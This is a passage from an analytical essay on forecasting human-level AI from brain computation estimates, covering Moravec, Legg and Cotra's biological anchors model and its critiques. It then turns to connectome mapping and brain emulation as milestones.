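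Moravec answered with a simple model, which assumes that AI needs 10^8 MIPS, that a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. The million-fold gap is 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines have enough computing power in year 20. If the same money pays for ten researchers with machines 100 times as powerful, they have enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, and so conceded that the date depends on the number of researchers as well as on the hardware. Hanson went further, arguing that if adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

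In the same exchange, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch challenged Moravec with the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had promised machines that could make huge numbers of logical inferences per second. In Duch's view, not much came of it. A lack of fast hardware can't explain that failure. Moravec could reply that the machines were still far below the brain's level, as he did when he noted that a mouse brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human one. That reply would mean that no failure before the 2020s could have counted against his argument.

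The revival of neural networks after 2012 fits the hypothesis much better. That year a network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its designers trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The main methods dated from the 1980s, so the algorithm existed well before the hardware it needed. In 2009 Legg had noticed that such cards made the training of large networks about 100 times faster. He guessed that within ten years this kind of research would produce learning systems able to fill the role of the brain's cortex. That was close to what happened, though mostly through methods he hadn't listed.

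AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, and later language models needed much of the text on the internet. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec agreed that intelligence would take "terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but he gave no direct answer when Hanson asked whether faster computers would supply it. Faster computers did later supply it, but only because people had meanwhile put a vast amount of writing online for other reasons. A forecaster who tracked only the price of computing would have missed this growth in available text.

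How much of the progress comes from hardware also depends on the level of performance being measured. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with one from about 20 years later. With the newer software, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computing, and with newer hardware, for less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore looks more important at the 1995 level of play, but software looks more important at the newer program's level, which the old program could hardly have reached on any hardware.

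The $1,000 price has fared worst. Companies spent far more than $20 million on computing to train today's most capable models, because they can copy a trained model and sell it to millions of customers. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and to copy the results into every robot. But he did not apply this idea to his forecast, and when a reader suggested in 1998 that a large investment might pay for itself, he replied that too few people saw the need.

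### Track records and hindsight

Armstrong and Sotala studied these forecasts among 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Expert forecasts commonly differed by 50 years. About a third of them (21 of 62) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

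That comparison contained a mistake. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* sorts the forecasters into groups and finds clear differences, with 54% of forecasts by AGI researchers falling 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. This doesn't show that any group was more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career, so the groups would differ somewhat even if none had special knowledge.

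Armstrong and Sotala criticize the method, which they call "Moore's law hence AI", for a reason that doesn't depend on those counts. They distinguish progress by grind, meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. People can predict grind fairly well, but a hardware forecast dates AI only if no new insight is needed, and they found that forecasters often didn't address whether one was. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859. The line between grind and insight is less sharp than it looked in 2012, since AI models built largely by adding computing power now prove hard theorems. That supports the report's hypothesis, but it doesn't let forecasters date a particular insight.

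Legg's forecast has the best reputation now, partly because he kept repeating it. In 2009 he gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. When Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed, Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar views, though he admitted he had probably selected them. TIME reports that in a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance by 2028. In the same interview he gave a 90% chance by 2050, so his median date had hardly moved but he had become much less certain about the late dates.

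He also predicted at the end of 2011 that a "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned. The nearest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, about three years late, and couldn't process sound. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now attaches the 2028 date to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI that covers the full range of human thought three to six years later. The 2009 post referred only to "roughly human level" AGI, which could mean either.

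People quote the forecasts that look good today and leave out others, such as those Moravec recounts making in the 1970s. Early in the decade he first estimated the brain's speed, at 10^12 operations per second. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years, and by the end of the decade he was talking about a supercomputer in 20 years. Both forecasts were conditional on money that never came, but someone who trusted his method in 1974 would have expected the hardware in the mid-1980s.

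The similar dates that several people got with this method are only a limited answer to the charge of hindsight, because these forecasters extrapolated the same hardware trend, read one another's work, and could have chosen other inputs. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from the brain's processing power and expected superhuman AI within the first third of this century. The choice of brain figure and machine price can move the date by about 32 years. With Moravec's 1988 brain figure and a $10 million machine, computers matched the brain by 2004. With Kurzweil's figure and a $1,000 machine, they will do so in about 2036 if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 18 months.

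## Forecasts from training compute with thresholds taken from biology

Where Moravec and Kurzweil priced the hardware to run a mind, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, priced the training. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when some company or government could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Her method has four steps:

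1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. This gives a probability distribution over many orders of magnitude.
2. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. For each future year, multiply the most anyone would spend on a single training run by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.
4. Find the share of the distribution that lies below the affordable amount. That share is the probability that someone can afford the training run by that year.

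Strictly speaking, the model forecasts when the compute will become affordable. Someone would still have to collect the data, build the training environment and decide to spend the money.

### Six thresholds

Cotra gave most weight to thresholds based on the size of the brain. She started from 10^15 FLOP per second, close to Carlsmith's central figure, and multiplied it by ten because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. She then estimated how many parameters a network running at that speed would have. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought a model would need to process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

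Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples rises with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, which gives

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the FLOP the model performs per second of its own experience, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant of about 1,700. H is what she calls the effective horizon, the seconds of experience that make up one training example.

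She applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, and an hour of play per example:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would have cost $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

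Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the horizon, which is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, they can tell almost at once. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had selected for this ability over whole lifetimes, so training it might take months or years of experience per example. But she also listed ways around the problem. Trainers can reward actions that usually work out well without waiting for the result, and a model can build a long argument out of short steps learned separately. OpenAI's Dota-playing program trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes, and won mainly through its skill in fast combat.

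Since a real task mixes skills with different horizons, its average, or effective, horizon depends on how quickly the number of examples needed falls as the horizon gets longer. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. She had no data to choose between these shares, so she split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

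METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, so it differs from a training horizon. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, conflates the two in his February 2026 retrospective when he argues that METR's results rule out the anchor based on seconds because AI can already do tasks of that length. If anything, the results support short training horizons, since language models learned much of what they know by predicting the next piece of text and can now complete tasks that take people hours. This evidence is only suggestive, because later training on longer tasks also contributed.

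The other three thresholds come from different biological facts. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, mainly because machines need much more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

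For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-like speed and the long horizon but allowed the model only one parameter for each of the human genome's 750 million bytes of information. The idea is that evolution searched for compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. She was doubtful because, by the same reasoning, the model that learns video games would have cost only two to three million dollars, and someone would probably have built it already.

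The evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Alexander gives this anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times the figure in the report. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. AlphaStar's training used less computation than she attributed to one second of evolution. By that comparison, it should have produced nothing cleverer than the first jellyfish-like animals.

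| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | None given | 10% |

The lifetime figure includes a correction. The uncorrected distribution had a median of 10^27 FLOP and implied a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies could afford that, but none had trained one. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

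The weights are Cotra's own judgments, and she says other people could reasonably choose different ones. In a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, says Cotra thought 10^35 FLOP had an even chance of being enough. That is twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training run used.

### From a threshold to 2052

Cotra's other inputs are trends in spending, compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists them alongside forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending would double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then grow with the economy. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5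 years, depending on the anchor.

These numbers roughly reproduce her date. If a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26. If better algorithms halve the compute required every three years, this is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. After 2025, spending and hardware each increase this effective compute by a factor of 1.32 a year and algorithms by a factor of 1.26, or 2.2 in all. Reaching 10^35 FLOP requires a further increase by a factor of about 80 million, which takes 23 years and gives a date of 2048.

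The full model, which uses distributions for the thresholds, gives slightly later dates. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, after allowing for things the model left out.

The compute forecast for 2025 was very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, did much worse. They expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years, but estimates of actual spending had passed their figure by 2023. Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090, with spending as the largest source of the difference.

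In August 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, partly because she corrected her estimate of hardware prices. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used as a reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and training runs used about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raise FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes only about three years, so most of the revision must have come from other changes in her views.

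### The error in the growth rate

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a model by Tom Davidson that extends Cotra's. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, so if software improves tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP from 2020. His model adds a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research and chip design, which makes effective compute grow faster. The loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Unlike Cotra, Davidson was forecasting AI that could perform every cognitive task as well as a professional, whatever happened to economic growth.

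John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, applies Crox's 2025 report card to Cotra's forecast as well. The measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from physical compute and 3.0 from algorithms. By Alexander's account, both forecasts had expected only 3.6-fold from the two together. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

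Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the forecast rate of about 30%. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the first of them. The newest needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image classification but could not yet measure progress toward a transformative model, which might also require advances in vision, language and movement together.

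Later research suggests that the adjustment should have gone the other way. The measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Hard tasks leave more room for improvement, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Epoch AI also finds that better training techniques and data cut the cost of developing models to about a third each year.

The table shows how each correction changes the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude, starting from 2020. The 3.6-fold rate includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 for physical compute.

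| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, without Cotra's adjustment | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Measured algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Measured algorithmic progress and physical compute | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

About four of the ten years come from Cotra's decision to adjust the study's rate downward, and about five more from the study's choice of an easy task. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components. But she was more worried about her estimate of hardware prices, which, as Hadshar notes, she called "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates.

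The 3.6-fold figure can't describe Cotra's whole forecast, because at that rate her median would have been 2042. Her inputs imply fast growth until 2025 and then only about 2.2-fold growth a year, partly because she expected spending to slow sharply. Alexander says she got spending nearly right, which is true up to 2025, but spending has since grown much faster than she assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, compared with 1.3-fold in Cotra's model. The companies' figures include the cost of serving customers, so they don't directly measure training budgets, but the gap is large.

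Her limit on spending may still matter. A training budget of $1 billion in 2025 that triples every year reaches $243 billion in 2030, which is close to 1% of American GDP. After that, growth would have to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which together would provide about fourfold a year if both continue at the rates above. Forecasts for the early 2030s therefore depend on most of the growth needed to reach the threshold happening before spending nears its limit.

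Alexander notes that the corrected model's revised date of 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. This does not show that the model works, because many of them got their expectations from the same compute trends. The model has passed a test on some of its inputs, but its main output, the date at which a given amount of compute transforms the economy, remains untested.

### Can one date AI from a brain at all?

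In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. This objection would stand even if every trend in the model were right. He compares compute to electric power, pointing out that nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could first draw the brain's 20 watts. How much compute a machine needs depends on how it works, and in 2021 nobody knew how the first AGI would work.

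He expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. If AGI came in 2040, it would come from a method nobody yet knew, and if it came in 2025 from a known method, her model would have been wrong anyway. He also doubted that the method she assumed would lead to AGI at all. He suspected that if the GPT design were scaled up to the size of a brain, its performance would level off not far above GPT-3's.

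Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had already proposed a reading of the report that avoids part of this objection. His Cold Takes blog post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the result as a rough upper limit. Cotra estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. If researchers find a cheaper route first, whether or not it resembles a brain, transformative AI arrives sooner. On this view, new methods are a reason to expect it before 2052, so Yudkowsky's prediction of them doesn't count against the report.

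The reply works only if the compute-heavy route would eventually produce AGI, which Yudkowsky denied. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, with enough compute and decades of further work, probably would succeed, so the two disagreed more about deep learning than about brains. Karnofsky's reading also makes the forecast less useful. If the 2050s are only a latest date, the forecast is compatible with AGI next year and can't be proved wrong before the 2050s. Cotra herself used the median as a rough central estimate, not simply as a latest date. She thought that routes needing less compute would bring the date forward, and that safety testing, regulation and shortages of data would push it back.

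In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made a sharper version of his argument that applies to effective compute in general. She asked what "2020 FLOP" means once algorithms have changed. A new method is worth ten times the compute only if the old method would have reached the same result with ten times as much. A chatbot built like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered with stock phrases, would not match GPT-3 at any size. Mark Xu, another commenter, replied that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that better algorithms mostly extend the range. Progress can then look smooth even though each method eventually stops improving. Kosoy accepted that this was possible but saw no reason why the relation between compute and performance should stay the same from one method to the next.

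So far it has held up better than she or Yudkowsky expected. Models descended from the GPT design now prove hard theorems and write software, so performance did not level off near GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten, the only clear break in trend since the report came around 2024, when companies began letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander doesn't count this as the kind of new method Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the date than about the reasons. He had argued that AGI would probably come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, and so far the evidence favours deep learning. His point about power consumption is harder to judge, since smooth growth in compute and performance doesn't show that the brain's compute is the right threshold.

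Two other critics tried to identify which parts of the model most influenced its results. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mainly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because after enough decades of falling hardware prices even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable. That fits the later decades of the forecast but has little to do with its error, which did not come from hardware prices. In an aside, nostalgebraist also pointed out that the whole forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and Cotra's largest mistake turned out to be in that forecast.

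Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 objection has held up best. He pointed out that Cotra had entered a range of values for the thresholds but only single values for the halving times of hardware prices and of the compute that algorithms need. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also said that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. In the table above, raising the algorithmic factor from 1.3 to 3.0 a year moves the date from 2042 to 2033 with no change in the threshold. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander reports for 2026.

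### How much of the forecast is neuroscience?

According to Astral Codex Ten, deleting every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. But Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to the distribution of training requirements. Both can be right, since removing anchors from both ends leaves the middle of the distribution where it was, while moving all the anchors by the same factor moves the middle too.

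The next table shows when effective compute, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, would reach each anchor's median at the two growth rates.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The thresholds for a human lifetime and for animal evolution differ by thirteen orders of magnitude in this table, but at the faster growth rate training compute reaches them only about 12 years apart. The later dates in that column are too early if spending reaches its limit around 2030. Even so, a forecaster in 2020 would have done better with the correct growth rate and a rough threshold than with exact knowledge of how the brain computes and the growth rates assumed at the time.

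Better neuroscience would still have narrowed the range somewhat. The brain's speed enters the formula twice, as the model's speed and through the number of parameters, so a tenfold error in it changes the training requirement by a factor of about 60. Carlsmith's mechanistic range runs from 100 times below Cotra's starting figure to 100 times above it. Using either end shifts the forecast date by about three and a half years if training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or six and a half if it grows 3.6-fold. The horizon matters more, because going from short to long raises the requirement by seven orders of magnitude. Neuroscientists haven't measured anything that corresponds to the horizon. Cotra inferred the long one from the time between generations of animals and the short one from the way existing AI models train.

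The assumption about size is also unconfirmed. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters on just one token per parameter would take 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Grok 4 took. Today's models must be much smaller than Cotra's transformative network, unless they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. They can already do intellectual work that she might have expected only from a network closer to the size of a brain. This suggests her central threshold is too high for such work, though it may not be too high for a model that multiplies economic growth by ten.

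If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was worth about 10^29 FLOP by 2020 standards, ten times the median of the lifetime anchor. Yet economic growth is nowhere near 30% a year. This counts against the lifetime anchor, though not decisively, because half of its distribution lies above the median and companies need time to put a new model to use. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP in 2027 or 2028.

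## Brain maps and brain simulations as milestones

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power and left engineers to find the software. Researchers who work on whole brain emulation want to copy the software too, by mapping a brain's neurons and synapses and running the map as a computer model. A faithful emulation of a human brain would be human-level AI even if nobody understood how it worked. Outsiders can also track progress by the number of neurons in the largest finished map.

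### How researchers make a connectome

Mapping every synapse in a brain destroys the brain. Researchers preserve its structure with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, since the thinnest branches of neurons are too fine for an ordinary light microscope. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron from slice to slice. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain.

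People then check the tracing, which is called proofreading. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one, so the uncorrected map lacks some real connections and contains some false ones. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million years of full-time work.

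### The largest maps since 1986

| Year | Nervous system | Neurons | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, combined from several animals |
| 2023 | Fruit fly larva, brain | About 3,000 | Complete |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | Complete |
| 2025 | Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 0.2% of the brain, mostly without proofreading |
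| 2026 | Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete |

Mapping the worm took John White and his colleagues 15 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, White's team tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. For the female fly, software did most of the tracing. According to FlyWire, the project behind the fly map, scientists and trained proofreaders began correcting the tracing in 2019 and published the result, with more than 50 million synapses, in October 2024.

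The male fly's map came out in a journal in September 2026, although Zanichelli and colleagues had counted it as finished in 2025. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the labour at the equivalent of 44 years, or about half an hour per neuron. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as covering the central brain, the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Part of the increase over the female map therefore comes from including the nerve cord.

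No larger complete map seems to have followed by December 2026. Groups at Harvard, Janelia and Google have been mapping a larval zebrafish brain, but it has only about 100,000 neurons, so a finished map would not break the record. The mouse block has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain and about ten times as many synapses, but many of its neurons extend beyond the block, so the map misses their connections outside it. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by the 2025 report.

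### When a complete mouse map might arrive

Between 1986 and 2026, the largest complete map grew from 302 neurons to the male fly's 166,700, a factor of about 550. That is 9.1 doublings, or one every 4.4 years. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's map, which is another 8.7 doublings. At the same rate, maps would reach a mouse brain around 2064 and a human brain around 2110.

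This forecast is weak because growth was far from steady. The record stayed in the hundreds of neurons for more than 30 years. A forecaster who did the calculation in 2023, just after the fly larva map, would have found a doubling time of 11 years and expected a mouse map in the 2180s. A year later, the adult female fly map would have moved that date to about 2062, more than 120 years earlier.

The record also depends on what laboratories choose to map. The Transmitter reports that Bock, whose images made the female fly's map possible, wants to use his equipment for many smaller projects that compare samples for other biologists, rather than for a bigger map.

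Cost is a more direct measure of feasibility. In today's money, mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the cost has halved roughly every 5.3 years. For mice, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, and Schons calculates that the total must fall to about $10 per neuron before a map of the whole mouse brain costs $1 billion. At the historical pace, that hundredfold fall would take 35 years, until around 2060. The long-run cost trend gives nearly the same date as the neuron count, and an earlier date would require costs to start falling much faster.

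Schons thinks this has happened. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years. By his account, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading made up at least 96% of the total, even though the estimate assumed only $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons now says that three new methods could make a complete mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million.

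The first method, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail. Researchers soak the brain in a polymer like the absorbent material in diapers, which then swells and expands the tissue with it. Light microscopes can't separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, but after a 20-fold expansion that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original brain. Light microscopes are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes, and they can also show coloured labels that identify particular molecules. The drawback is that a 20-fold expansion in every direction multiplies the volume by 8,000, so a mouse brain swells to about 3.5 litres.

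E11 Bio, a research non-profit, is working on the second method, which gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins. Antibodies then stain the proteins in different colours. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, give about a million combinations. If tracing software loses a neuron at a damaged spot, it can look on the other side for a fragment with the same combination. So far E11 Bio has shown only that the idea works on a small scale.

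The third is PATHFINDER, a program that Google Research released in 2025. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of human-checked neurons to judge whether a proposed join produces something shaped like a real neuron. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which brings the rate to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If each of those hours is an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, or 3,300 person-years. That is 75 times the labour that went into the male fly, which is large but no longer unrealistic.

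An 80-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million. Adding its imaging costs gives $290 million to $560 million, which fits the estimate later in Schons's essay that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. His opening figure of $100 million therefore also requires much cheaper imaging. Expansion microscopy might provide it, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the systems that have imaged whole mouse brains quickly did so at a lower resolution. Other groups have reached the resolution that tracing needs in smaller samples, so someone still has to combine that resolution with fast whole-brain imaging.

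The US National Institutes of Health has a slower schedule. Its programme, which began in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A finished map looks more plausible in the second half of the 2030s than in 2031, and much more plausible than in 2064, because the 2064 date doesn't account for an improvement in proofreading that has already happened.

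### Why a map is not a working model

Researchers have had a map of the worm's nervous system for 40 years but still can't emulate it. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet but reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects the other. The neuroscientist Jakob Macke explains in a Michigan Public story (2024) that a wiring diagram shows how information could flow from one place to another but not which route it takes.

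Francesco Randi and colleagues tested this in 2023 by activating single neurons in the worm's head with light and recording how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often didn't travel as the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 such signalling chemicals, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections also differ from one worm to another.

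The most complete models of the worm reproduce only a little of its behaviour. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates 136 neurons inside a virtual body that follows a chemical trail with the worm's characteristic zigzag. Zhao and colleagues checked their models of individual neurons against electrical recordings for five cells. They used a program to adjust the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recorded activity. Many different settings might produce the same match, so a good match doesn't show that the model works as the worm does.

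Better recordings would narrow the possibilities, but researchers need far more of them. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the errors shrank as they added data.

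Schons argues that the worm is unusually hard to record, so critics give it too much weight. It twists as it crawls, and its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second, which makes each neuron hard to track. This explains some of the delay, but even when researchers hold the worm still, their best recordings cover only about half its neurons.

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a simulation from the map of the female fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs until it fires, though the total decays over time. The team inferred from each neuron's chemical transmitter whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, in reasonable agreement with experiments on real flies. The model also reproduced a grooming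 circuit.

This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some short paths from sensation to movement, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, most of which stayed silent in the simulation. The model doesn't simulate hunger, learning or flight. Macke and his collaborators needed more than wiring to model the fly's motion vision, so they also trained their network to detect motion. The trained network predicted the activity of real cells.

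The Fudan University simulation had the opposite problem, because it included every neuron of a human brain but had no connectome. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution that Schons describes as a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They simulated only about five minutes of brain time. A forecaster tracking the number of simulated neurons would have seen it reach the human level in 2024, but human-level AI did not result. The signal was false because the number of neurons in a simulation depends on the size of the computer, not on knowledge of the brain.

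### Missing recordings and rules for learning

To set the properties of a model's neurons, researchers want to record every neuron in a living brain while the animal behaves normally, and then map the same brain. They haven't recorded even 90% of the neurons at once in any species. The best recordings of larval zebrafish cover about 80% of the brain, usually too slowly to separate individual spikes. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain.

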